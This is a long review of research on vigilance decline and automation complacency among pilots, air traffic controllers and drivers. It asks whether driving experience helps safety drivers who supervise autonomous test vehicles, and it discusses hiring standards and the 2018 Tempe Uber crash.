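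The pilot's role had a clearer effect on mind wandering than the level of automation did. Monitoring pilots reported off-task thoughts at 37 percent of probes when their colleague used the highest level of automation and 33 percent when the colleague flew by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants also took turns as the pilot flying. With the same automation on, they reported off-task thoughts at 21 percent of probes as the pilot flying and 41 percent as the pilot monitoring. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots feel less involved when they only monitor. A test driver is responsible for the controls, so his role may be closer to that of the pilot flying, and his mind may wander less than a monitoring pilot's.

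### Steady performance at a poor level

Extensive experience doesn't make a monitor immune to lapses, since 15 of the 16 pilots missed at least one routine callout with a researcher sitting behind them. But the misses did not increase over time. Casner and Schooler found no significant difference between the first, second and third callouts of a descent, and pilots' minds wandered at least as much at the start as later. Misses depended far more on what a pilot was doing when a callout came due than on how long he had been watching.

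Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots can start daydreaming at once because they already know how seldom the task needs their attention. Beginners in a laboratory take a while to learn this, and their attention fades as they do. As in the expectancy account, experts' performance would then decline less because it starts lower, not because it ends higher. This remains a hypothesis because the study included no beginners.

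Performance did not appear to decline, but this is also uncertain because each of the three averages is based on about 47 callouts. At a success rate near 75 percent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, even before accounting for each pilot contributing several callouts. The pilots' success rate could have fallen by 10 points over a descent, about as much as that of Mackworth's watchers fell in half an hour, and the test would probably not have detected it.

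Casner and Schooler argue that some drop should have appeared, since most of the decrement in laboratory studies occurs within the first 15 minutes. But laboratory watchers usually work without interruption, while these pilots were busy with other duties at 22 percent of probes. The pilots were also asked every two minutes what they were thinking about, which gave them a small break and perhaps reminded them to concentrate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about vigilance during a quiet hour of cruising, or during a test driver's second hour on an uneventful road.

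A callout also differs from most targets in vigilance research because the pilot knows the altitude is coming and has to remember to announce it, whereas a test driver doesn't know what error to expect or when. A pilot who misses a callout may have seen the altitude and not announced it.

The same sessions gave some indication of how experience helps pilots after something has gone wrong. In other flights, which the pilots flew by hand, they still scanned instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well despite years of using automation. They had more frequent and significant problems working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures, and their performance on such tasks was related to how often their minds wandered when the automation was on.

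### Checking less because the system works

Automation complacency means checking an automated system poorly because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) describes the method in more detail. Twenty-four non-pilots did three computer tasks at once: keeping a moving target centred, managing the fuel in a set of tanks, and supervising an automated system that monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the automation missed.

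For half of the participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures than those with varying reliability.

This comparison helps separate complacency from the vigilance decrement. Both groups had watched for the same length of time, and the automation missed the same number of failures on average for both, so neither time on task nor the rarity of failures can explain the difference between them. The groups differed in how predictable the automation had been. People who had seen its reliability change apparently kept checking it.

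In the 1993 experiment, another 16 people only had to watch the gauges. They caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. In Mackworth's experiments, people's performance declined even though watching was all they had to do. Complacency seems to need something else that competes for attention, which in the 1993 experiment was steering and fuel management. In a self-driving car it might be a phone, a conversation or a daydream, though the experiment did not test any of these.

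During someone's first session with a system, complacency and the vigilance decrement can look the same, because complacency also grows gradually as the person learns that the system is reliable. The two should differ after a rest. Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after half an hour off, but a test driver who has stopped checking because the car never errs would presumably come back from lunch trusting it as much as before. His checking might not decline during a shift, because he would already be complacent when it started.

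In a 2005 experiment that Singh and colleagues review, people caught fewer automation failures as each session went on, and fewer in the second session than in the first. If they rested between sessions, learned trust in the automation would explain the drop from the first session to the second better than tiredness. In a related experiment, telling participants whether they were succeeding or failing had no overall effect on how many failures they caught, although feedback had slowed the decline in performance on ordinary vigilance tasks.

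Putting the automated gauges in the middle of the screen didn't help either. Singh and colleagues conclude that people failed to pay attention to the gauges rather than failed to look at them. If so, a camera that checks whether a test driver's eyes are on the road would miss some lapses in attention.

Greater reliability makes complacency worse. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, had 120 people supervise automation of low, moderate or high reliability, and found more complacency when reliability was constantly high. More reliable automation also leaves fewer failures to find, so some of this may be the tendency to miss rare targets. Even the best automation in the 1993 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so drivers have far more reason to stop checking a car that errs once a day.

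### How strong is the evidence about experts and practice?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a widely known review, concludes that complacency affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Automation bias means wrongly following an automated aid's advice or failing to act because the aid gave no warning. The review concludes that experts show this bias too, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

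In a 1993 follow-up to the original complacency experiment, pilots did the flight simulation. According to Singh and colleagues, they became complacent in a similar way to the non-pilots. This is good evidence that flying experience doesn't make people immune to complacency, but it doesn't show that experience makes no difference. The simulation may also have given the pilots little chance to use what they knew. A real engine fault usually has effects elsewhere in the aircraft that a pilot might recognise, but a simplified gauge on a desktop computer offers few such clues.

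The evidence on practice is narrower than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion suggests. In one experiment, participants practised all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before the automation took over the gauges, and the longer practice did not reduce complacency. In the 2005 experiment, people with more practice caught somewhat more failures, but the difference wasn't significant. An extra half hour is very little experience, and doing a task by hand teaches people nothing about how the automation fails. These experiments support the conclusion for "simple" practice, but they do not show that months of practice in catching a system's errors would be useless.

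Well-timed manual work can help people monitor automation. In 1993, Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy had people supervise automation that caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions. Halfway through the second session, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes, after a 30-second warning. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than before. A test driver could do something similar by driving the car manually for ten minutes every hour. Because the benefit came from doing the job during the session rather than from years of experience, an experienced driver might need this as much as a new one.

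Experience with a particular system could either reduce or increase complacency. Singh and colleagues list inexperience with the equipment, along with fatigue and high workload, among the conditions in which a pilot's trusting attitude turns into complacent behaviour. Someone who knows the system well may know where it tends to fail, but they have also often seen it work, which could make them trust it more.

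### Controllers who monitor instead of directing traffic

Air traffic controllers faced a similar change in the 1990s under proposals known as Free Flight. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would mainly monitor them. Researchers tested experienced controllers under these conditions before anyone introduced them.

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, had controllers from several American centres work four 30-minute scenarios in which they either directed moderate or heavy traffic as usual or only watched it. The researchers measured situation awareness, the controllers' grasp of what the aircraft were doing, by how quickly they answered questions about them. Controllers answered more slowly when they only watched. Heavier traffic made them much slower still when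 they were watching, but made no difference when they were directing. They also remembered more aircraft positions after directing traffic than after watching it.

The controllers did not notice the loss. They reported that watching was less work and that their awareness was as good as usual. The number and length of their fixations did not change, but their eyes moved between objects on the screen in a more structured order when they only watched. In the 1982 comparison with students, controllers also rated themselves as more attentive but slowed down just as much. Supervisors therefore can't rely on experienced monitors to say when they have lost track.

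In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave fully qualified controllers an aid that warned of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload. When the aid usually worked but was imperfect, however, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

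The same two researchers had compared active and passive control in 2001, using 18 controllers and simulated Free Flight traffic. The controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they monitored passively than when they actively controlled traffic, and worse in heavy traffic than in moderate traffic. The researchers recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft. As with the pilots who took turns flying and monitoring, the same kind of expert did better with an active role.

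The 30-minute scenarios are evidence that a passive role lowers experts' performance overall. They do not show that passive controllers decline faster, because they compared two ways of working, not the early and late parts of a long watch, and had no group of beginners. A company that turns professional drivers into monitors may lose some of the skill it hired them for as soon as they stop driving, before any vigilance decrement begins.

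### Controllers' errors over a real shift

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reported no evidence that controllers' vigilance declined significantly within the two hours that American rules let them work at one position. This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because the book also describes vigilance studies in working control rooms as very rare.

Some evidence seems to suggest that controllers make more errors early in a session than late. Stager and Hameluck examined 265 operating irregularities at Canadian centres. About 40 percent occurred in the controller's first 30 minutes at a position, 70 percent within an hour, and 85 percent within 90 minutes. Controllers may make the most errors just after taking over, while they are still forming a picture of the traffic, although Stager and Hameluck found no direct support for this.

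The percentages alone can't show whether the risk fell, because they don't account for how many controllers were still working. Suppose that 100 controllers start at a position, 75 stay for a second half hour, and 37 or 38 stay for the third and fourth. If each controller makes errors at a constant rate, 40 percent of all errors will occur in the first half hour and 30 percent in the second, just as in the Canadian data. To detect a vigilance decrement, or its opposite, researchers would need the number of errors per hour worked.

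Canadian controllers also made most of their recorded errors when traffic was light or moderate. This might mean that quiet periods are dangerous, or only that they are common. The National Research Council accepts that very low workload can harm performance, but notes that busy controllers protect themselves, for example by spacing aircraft further apart or delaying less important tasks.

The book also describes the study of radar operators at North Bay as having 16 experienced operators and a mixture of simulated and live aircraft, which matches the study that the mammogram researchers counted as finding no decrement. Operators did slow down, but only on the night shift, with one size of sector, and for aircraft without transponders, the devices that transmit an aircraft's identity. A reader could fairly summarise this result as showing a decrement or as showing none.

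Harder judgements may produce a larger decline in air traffic control too. In an experiment after the 1982 comparison, students watched 16 aircraft for two hours. They detected every transponder malfunction, which appeared as a row of Xs, and hardly slowed down. They also had to spot pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on the same path. They missed 4 percent of these in the first hour and 13 percent in the second, and their average detection time rose from about 19 to 28 seconds. Comparing aircraft is closer to a controller's real work than spotting an impossible jump in altitude, so this task would be a better test of whether experience slows the decline, but only students took it.

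Experienced controllers seem more willing to act. In a 1981 study described by the National Research Council, Bisseret found that experts called for a correction on weaker evidence than trainees did. He thought the trainees hesitated because they were less certain of their judgement. This suggests that experience need not make people reluctant to intervene, even though targets are rare in many monitoring jobs. But controllers routinely correct aircraft and can watch what happens next, whereas a test driver in a good car seldom has reason to intervene.

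## Driving experience, hazard detection and takeover

Pilots and controllers learn to monitor as part of their jobs, whereas a newly hired test driver has mostly learned to drive. How much his driving experience helps depends on which part of the task it improves. To prevent a crash, he must look at the right part of the road, recognise a hazard there, and brake or steer in time. Many experiments measure these steps as a single reaction time. Others sound an alarm, so the driver doesn't have to notice the hazard himself. Both kinds of experiment can make experienced drivers look like better monitors when they are better at only part of the task.

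### Looking at the road

Drivers look at the road less when driving is partially automated. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, cite an experiment in which people looked at the road for 76 percent of their driving time in manual mode and 64 percent with the automation on.

Someone who looks away may still be thinking about the drive, so Jalal Eddine and colleagues also tested what drivers remembered seeing. Twenty-seven volunteers drove a simulator for ten minutes in each mode, passing billboards with well-known logos, and then took a surprise memory test. With the automation on, they were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos afterwards, so some of their attention had gone to things unrelated to supervising the car.

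Professional drivers may be better at keeping their eyes on the road. Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, fitted eye trackers to ten truck drivers who averaged 14 years in the job. They drove in pairs between Munich and Nuremberg, about two hours each way. The rear truck followed the front one automatically while the rear driver watched the traffic and the system. Each driver took both positions and, for comparison, also drove the route in an ordinary truck.

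Contrary to their expectations, the researchers found no reliable sign that supervising drivers looked at the road less or felt sleepier than in ordinary driving. Supervising drivers spent about 5 percent of their looking time on the system's display, compared with 6 percent in ordinary driving. Only the lead drivers, who were steering for themselves, looked at the road reliably less than usual.

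This is mildly encouraging, but the gaze comparison used complete data from only six drivers and covered only one five-minute stretch from the middle of each drive, so it can't show whether they looked away more as the drive went on. The automation was also meant to run for only 82 of the 145 kilometres, and traffic and technical faults repeatedly interrupted it. In the half minute after it returned control, the drivers in the rear truck spent 42 percent of the time looking at the display. Their fourteen years of driving trucks did not prevent this, presumably because the display was new to them.

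Experience also affects which parts of the road drivers check. A latent hazard is a danger that has not appeared yet, such as a pedestrian who may step out from behind a parked truck. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness*, cite earlier work showing that experienced drivers anticipate hazards better than inexperienced ones. Novices more often fail to check places where a hazard could be hidden.

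### Recognising danger early

Psychologists usually measure hazard perception by showing people film shot from a driver's seat and asking them to respond as soon as they foresee a conflict with other traffic. The score is their average response time. Experienced drivers typically respond sooner, but the score depends on both seeing the hazard and deciding that it matters. A novice who spots a wobbling cyclist immediately but doesn't expect trouble gets the same slow score as one who never saw him.

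Researchers have found evidence for both explanations. Some eye-tracking studies suggest that novices are worse at detecting hazards. However, Huestegge and colleagues found that novices looked at hazards in still pictures as quickly as expert drivers, but took longer to evaluate them. Other researchers have measured how well people predict hazards, which depends less on how risky they judge those hazards. Experienced drivers still did better than novices, and the difference was clearer when the clues were less obvious.

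Some studies have failed to reproduce the advantage that others found, possibly because their tests differed so much. Experienced drivers can also still improve. In 2013, Horswill and colleagues reported that even highly experienced drivers benefited from brief training in hazard perception.

These results complicate the claim that experience mainly helps after a driver has noticed a hazard, because recognising a hazard earlier is part of noticing it. Suppose a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it 1.5 seconds later. Two drivers each take one second to brake once they recognise a hazard. The experienced driver knows a child may follow the ball, so he reacts to the ball and brakes 1 second after it appears. The novice sees the ball too, but reacts only to the child and brakes at 2.5 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the novice's car travels another 21 metres in those extra 1.5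 seconds.

That knowledge only helps if he is paying attention when the ball appears. Suppose that late in a drive he is daydreaming one time in five, and that when he is, he notices the child but not the ball. He then brakes after 2.5 seconds, as the novice does, so his average rises from 1.0 to 1.3 seconds. The novice's average stays at 2.5 because he never used the ball as a warning. The experienced driver is still much safer, but only his performance has declined. If experience works this way, it improves detection without protecting drivers from the vigilance decrement.

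### Tired novices and tired veterans

In *Sleepiness and hazard perception while driving*, Smith, Horswill and colleagues (2009) tested whether sleepiness slows hazard perception more in novices than in experienced drivers. The 34 novices were aged 17 to 24 and had driven for less than three years. The 33 experienced drivers were aged 28 to 36 and had driven for at least ten. Each participant was tested at either 10 a.m. or 3 a.m., using videos of real traffic conflicts filmed locally.

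The experienced drivers identified hazards significantly faster than the novices. Novices tested at 3 a.m. were significantly slower than those tested at 10 a.m., but the time of the test made relatively little difference to the experienced drivers. The journal version, *Hazard perception in novice and experienced drivers* (2009), covers 32 novices and 30 experienced drivers and reports a significant interaction between sleepiness and experience.

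Protection from the vigilance decrement would show up as the same kind of interaction, but with a comparison between the beginning and end of a watch instead of two times of day. An easy test is also less likely to hide a decline here than it would be with hit rates, because these experienced drivers could still have responded more slowly.

The result is also uncertain because different people took the test at each hour, with only about 15 or 16 in each combination of experience and time. A few unusually slow novices in the night group could have produced much of the effect. The experienced drivers were also older, and young adults seem to be more susceptible to sleepiness, so age could account for some of the apparent effect of experience. A better comparison would help separate the two by including people who learned to drive at 30.

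Even if the result is right, it concerns sleepiness rather than the effect of time on task. Sleepiness depends largely on how long someone has been awake and on the body's daily rhythm, so a driver can be sleepy in the first minute of a shift. The vigilance decrement can appear within half an hour even in someone who slept well. A short break from the task can reverse the decrement but does not replace a night's sleep. Smith and colleagues also calculated one average response time for each person, which can't show whether experience slows a decline during a watch.

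The two problems overlap, because supervising an automated car can make people sleepy. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, drivers showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes of automated driving, and several closed their eyes for extended periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they lacked sleep, and only after about 40 minutes. If sleepiness causes part of the decline in a long automated drive, and if experience protects hazard perception from sleepiness, experience could reduce that part. Nobody has combined the two findings to show that it does, and the drivers in the 3 a.m. test had to keep responding to hazards, which is more stimulating than watching a car that seldom needs help.

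### Forty minutes of watching an automated car

Three experiments by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton provide more direct evidence that drivers' vigilance declines during automated driving. In the first, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they detected. They also found the task demanding and distressing.

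In 2019 the same team varied the task's difficulty. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students and averaging just under 20 years old, travelled at 60 miles an hour along a straight, foggy road in a car that controlled its own steering and speed. Other cars were stopped at the intersections, and about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Participants had to press a button when they saw one of these. A stopped car appeared every two seconds for half the participants and every four seconds for the rest. The cars either alternated between left and right or appeared on either side at random.

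Detections fell from the first ten minutes to the second ten, with no reliable change after that. Over the whole drive, they fell by 20 percent in the hardest version of the task and 6 percent in the easiest, though this difference was not statistically reliable. People detected more hazards throughout when the cars came slowly or in predictable places. Many of the older laboratory studies also found that most of the decline came early, so the first half hour of a test driver's shift may matter more than the number of hours he works.

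The practice drive may have caused part of the decline. One in ten stopped cars was dangerous in practice, so the drivers, like Colquhoun and Baddeley's participants, may have started out expecting too many hazards and then adjusted. Their false alarms fell along with their detections, which fits this explanation. But false alarms stayed steady in the 2018 experiment, which also had a higher share of hazards in practice than in the test. The researchers add that a change in expectations cannot explain why the 2019 drivers also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones.

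They took this loss of sensitivity as evidence that the task had used up the drivers' mental resources. Lapses in attention could also explain the loss. Each stopped car was visible for only 325 milliseconds, so a driver who glanced at the dashboard at the wrong moment would miss it completely, and missing cars of both kinds lowers the calculated sensitivity. A real hazard usually stays in view longer, so a driver whose attention returns a second later can often still respond. A short lapse is therefore more likely to cause a miss in the simulated task than in most driving.

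A third experiment, reported in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024), compared the two modes and again asked people to pick out dangerously stopped cars. Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that performance did not change over time in manual mode, but in automated mode drivers raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. The rise in false alarms makes it unlikely that the drivers had only become more reluctant to report a hazard.

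*Mind the road*, a simulator study that also recorded brain activity, gives weaker support. On average, neither time spent driving nor driving mode (manual or automated) significantly affected how fast people responded to hazards. But the two interacted significantly, with responses slowing slightly over time during automated driving and staying fairly stable during manual driving. Drivers' lane position became less steady over time, so manual driving did not preserve all aspects of performance.

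Greenlee's three experiments varied the difficulty of the task and whether the car drove itself, but none was designed to test driving experience. Participants in the 2019 study had held a licence for an average of 3.5 years, which the researchers reported only to describe the sample. Experienced drivers would also have little chance to use their skill at anticipating other road users, because the task is to judge in a third of a second whether a grey car is 38 centimetres too far forward. In that respect it resembles spotting the impossible altitude jumps that Thackray and Touchstone showed to controllers, whose performance declined as much as the students' did.

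If steering and braking help keep a driver's attention on the road, someone with 20 years of manual driving has spent those years in the conditions that best sustain attention. That driver may never have had to stay alert without those tasks, and may not know how bad they are at it. Greenlee told Rice Magazine that "the driver must stay alert" until automated systems can respond in every situation. But participants in his experiments rated the work as demanding even as their performance fell, so asking people to try harder may not achieve much.

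### Responding to an alarm

Greenlee and his colleagues studied whether drivers notice hazards without being alerted, which most research on takeovers leaves out. Researchers usually study prompted takeovers, in which the car sounds an alarm or flashes a warning, and they time the driver from that signal. In an unprompted takeover, the driver has to notice the problem himself. A driver whose mind has wandered for ten minutes may still respond quickly to an alarm, because the alarm ends the lapse. In one test on a German motorway, 31 people became drowsy to varying degrees before the car signalled them to take over, and drowsiness had no statistically significant effect on how long they took.

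Prompted takeovers are common in research on Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may do something else until prompted to take over. Experienced drivers seem to recover faster after the prompt. Earlier research had found that drivers aged 18 to 22 needed at least eight seconds' warning to become as aware of the road as people who had been driving manually throughout. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, repeated the test with middle-aged drivers. Some drove a simulator manually, while others let it drive and received an alert 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a latent hazard.

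The middle-aged drivers anticipated more of the hazards than the younger drivers had, and needed less time to become as aware as manual drivers. The alert prompted them to start looking but didn't indicate where the danger was, so they had to work out for themselves that, say, a parked truck might hide a pedestrian. This supports the idea that experience improves recognition, but the experiment only shows how experience helps drivers just after an alert has brought their attention back to the road. Age could again explain some of the difference, although age and experience usually have opposite effects on reaction speed.

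Truck drivers also respond quickly when the vehicle alerts them to take over. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, tested professional truck drivers on a track in Germany and analysed the results of 20, who drove an average of about 64,000 kilometres a year. While the truck drove itself, they could play a geography quiz on a tablet. At the end of a straight, they usually got a ten-second countdown before taking over. At other times they got a red warning to take control immediately, and sometimes the truck also swerved.

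On average, drivers took less than 2.4 seconds to react in every situation, and only 0.81 seconds when the truck swerved. In a simulator study that the same team published in 2019, 99.7 percent of 755 takeovers took no more than 2.82 seconds. The researchers cite an average of 2.96 seconds from studies of car drivers and suggest that professional experience might explain the difference. But the studies differed in many other ways, and Lotz and colleagues knew of no direct comparison between car and truck drivers. People may also grab the wheel faster when a truck swerves, regardless of experience.

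The drivers also had very little time to lose concentration. Automation worked only on the track's four-kilometre straights, and the minimum speed was 90 kilometres an hour, so no stretch of automated driving could last longer than 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The drivers then had to steer manually through a steep curve. Lotz and colleagues rightly describe the drivers' reaction times as what one can expect under optimal conditions. We can infer almost nothing from them about how the same drivers would respond after an hour.

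Fast reactions in real automated cars can be misleading for a similar reason. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in an earlier analysis of the research literature. Even if the manufacturers' drivers were mostly paid test drivers, this difference doesn't necessarily show that experience or training works. Many research participants were reading or watching videos when the alarm sounded, while a test driver should have been watching the road. An average takeover time also leaves out cases where the driver never took over.

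Suppose that a test driver notices nine of every ten errors at the start of a shift and seven of every ten at the end, and always steers 0.8 seconds after noticing. His average reaction time would stay at 0.8 seconds, while the share of errors he missed would triple. To detect this decline, his employer would need a separate record of the errors, so that it could count the ones he missed.

Reaction time is also a poor measure of whether the driver understood the situation. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get ready to steer or brake did not vary much between takeover scenarios, possibly because this step is largely reflexive. In another simulator experiment, drivers who had paid little attention to the road got ready to intervene as fast as the others, but reacted late and more often did the wrong thing. An experienced driver could therefore have their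 hands on the wheel within a second and still need several more to understand what is wrong.

### Training people to take over

Some of this speed doesn't require years of driving. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues divided 48 people who had held a licence for no more than a year into three groups of 16. The first group learned only the basics of using the automation. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility, partly by discussing real crashes. The third received the same lessons as the second and then practised the steps of a takeover. All three groups later responded to takeover requests in a simulator while doing another task.

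Both groups with extra training looked back at the road and took over faster than the group that had learned only the basics (p < 0.0001 for each), so instruction without practice was enough to produce this improvement. The group that practised also steered more smoothly, scanned a wider area and less often looked away from the road for more than two seconds. These benefits are less certain because their p-values were between 0.03 and 0.05, and the researchers measured many outcomes, some of which could have reached significance by chance.

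The emphasis of the training may matter. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which training about the driver's responsibility led to faster takeovers than training about the system's limitations. In their own experiment, the groups did not differ in how much they trusted the automation, so the trained drivers did not improve merely by becoming suspicious of it.

These results show that new drivers can learn to respond faster to an alarm, so the need for a fast response is a poor reason for an employer to insist on long driving experience. They don't show that trained novices match experienced drivers, because the experiment included no experienced group. The reduction in long glances away is more relevant to monitoring, because it could help a driver notice an error that sets off no alarm. But the training prepared people to be interrupted while doing something else, and the experiment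 did not test whether it would keep someone watching through a long, uneventful drive.

### Noticing without an alarm

A test driver can't wait for the car to ask for help, because the most dangerous errors are often the ones it fails to detect. The nearest thing to a study of expert drivers in this position is *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues. They analysed recordings of eight senior Dutch driving assessors, who train the people who conduct driving tests. Each assessor sat in the back of a car at a dummy steering wheel, with a screen in place of a windscreen, while a hidden professional driver imitated an automated system in real traffic jams.

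The assessors could take over whenever they liked, and some takeovers were prompted. The researchers had told them they didn't need to watch the road while the system was active, but they generally watched it anyway, stayed physically ready to act and tried to anticipate conflicts. They also saw a need to intervene before the system prompted them, to keep traffic flowing. Bisseret's expert controllers similarly called for corrections on weaker evidence than trainees did.

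These assessors seem well suited to supervising an automated car, but the experiment made it unusually easy for them to stay attentive. They had to say what they were seeing and thinking throughout the drive, which made the traffic hard to ignore, and an experimenter sat beside them to remind them if they fell silent. The drives were also fairly short, and traffic jams give a driver plenty to watch. Because the assessors judge other people's driving for a living, they may have wanted to set a good example. The experiment included no novices, so we cannot tell how much of the assessors' behaviour came from expertise. Bazilinskyy and colleagues limit their conclusion to short periods of use.

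The experiments with professional drivers did not test how well they detect hazards without warnings during a long automated drive, which is what matters most to a company testing automated cars. Castritius and colleagues followed truck drivers on two-hour trips, but measured where they looked and how sleepy they felt, not whether they noticed hazards. Lotz and colleagues measured how fast truck drivers took over, but warned them every time and always ran the automation for less than three minutes. Greenlee and colleagues measured hazard detection without warnings over 40 minutes, but did not compare experienced drivers with beginners.

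A study could combine these methods by putting professional and newly licensed drivers through the same long simulator drive, in which the automation occasionally makes errors without setting off an alarm. Some errors should give early clues that an experienced driver could use, such as the car failing to slow for a ball in the road, while others should be equally obvious to anyone. Each error should occur early in the drive for some drivers and late for others. Eye tracking would show whether drivers who missed an error had been looking at it. If the professionals kept their advantage on errors with early clues but declined as fast as the new drivers on the obvious ones, their experience would be helping them read the road but not stay alert.

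## Hiring experienced drivers to supervise autonomous test vehicles

Companies that test automated cars must choose drivers without knowing whether professionals stay alert longer than beginners. Regulators and industry groups set detailed requirements for candidates' driving skill but hardly any for their monitoring ability.

### What a test driver needs to qualify

California finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires test drivers to monitor the road, supervise the vehicle and its automated system, and be able to take control immediately. Drivers must have held a valid licence for the past three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. They must also have had no conviction or licence suspension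 for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years.

The manufacturer then trains the driver in a programme that must cover what the automated system can and cannot do, defensive driving, and practice at recovering from hazardous situations. An "experienced driver" must give some of the instruction. The rules define this as someone who meets the licence and record conditions and has become skilled with the manufacturer's technology. Experience here means experience with the automated system, and three years on the road are enough.

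The industry's own recommendations are similar. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) advises companies to look for three years' driving experience, check the candidate's record, test his basic driving skill, screen him for drugs, and look into any criminal history.

| | California DMV | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium |
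|---|---|---|
| Years of driving | Valid licence for three years | Three years' experience |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, ten years without drink- or drug-driving | No serious violation in three years |
| Training on the vehicle | Manufacturer's own programme | Classroom, closed course with staged faults, then supervised driving on public roads |
| Test of sustained monitoring | None | None |

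A minimum of three years' driving experience keeps out beginners but doesn't select experts. In the study that tested hazard perception at 3 a.m., drivers with less than three years' experience counted as novices, and the experienced group had driven for at least ten. An employer who requires 10 or 20 years goes well beyond either set of conditions.

The consortium warns that as the technology improves and failures become rarer, test drivers must stay vigilant for longer. Its main remedy at the hiring stage is a series of interviews and questionnaires to find people with a "safety mindset", who like new technology but expect it to fail. Interviewers can find out whether a candidate trusts automation too much, but not how well he will watch after an hour in which nothing has failed. The air traffic controllers who rated themselves as more attentive than students slowed down just as much as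 the students did.

Training addresses vigilance more directly. The consortium recommends teaching drivers to recognise when their attention is slipping and having them practise takeovers on a closed course while instructors introduce faults. This practice is useful, but frequent staged faults can also teach trainees to expect faults more often than they occur in real driving. Later evaluations cover drivers' knowledge of the current system and their driving skills, but still not their ability to keep watching.

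The consortium pays more attention to working hours than to the task of watching. It suggests a baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours, adjusted for the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the system. It acknowledges that there is no definitive body of research on shift limits for test drivers, and points to existing limits for pilots, controllers, truck drivers and train crews. In the laboratory studies, most of the decline in vigilance happens within two hours, which is before the first break on this schedule.

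California requires a company that uses remote drivers, who control a vehicle from elsewhere, to describe how it assesses the risk of fatigue and how it will reduce that risk. The sections of its rules on qualifying and training drivers who sit in the car contain no such requirement, although drivers of heavy commercial vehicles must follow their industry's limits on working hours.

Other standards largely build on the same work. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), usually called J3018, covers test driver training and the conduct of road tests. SAE International (2020) said the 2020 revision incorporated the consortium's recommendations and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice.

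Britain updated its guidance on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Under an earlier text, *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling*, the safety driver should monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems so that he can resume control even without a prompt from the system, which means he has to notice problems without an alarm. In China, *Technical requirements for operation safety testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2024), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation in force since October 2024, has a separate chapter on the test driver or safety officer.

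### The operator in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail the person supervising the car.

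The Uber operator was 44 and had been in the job for nine months. Uber required candidates to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience, depending on age, and no more than three minor violations in the past three years. Her record showed no reportable crashes and four violations in ten years, the latest two for speeding. Those two might have ruled her out under California's present limit of one violation point, but one case isn't enough to conclude that people who speed are also worse at monitoring.

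She had completed Uber's three-week training programme and later refresher classes. The programme included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, meant to teach operators to look out for jaywalking pedestrians. Since her training she had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Nobody had reprimanded her, and Uber had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

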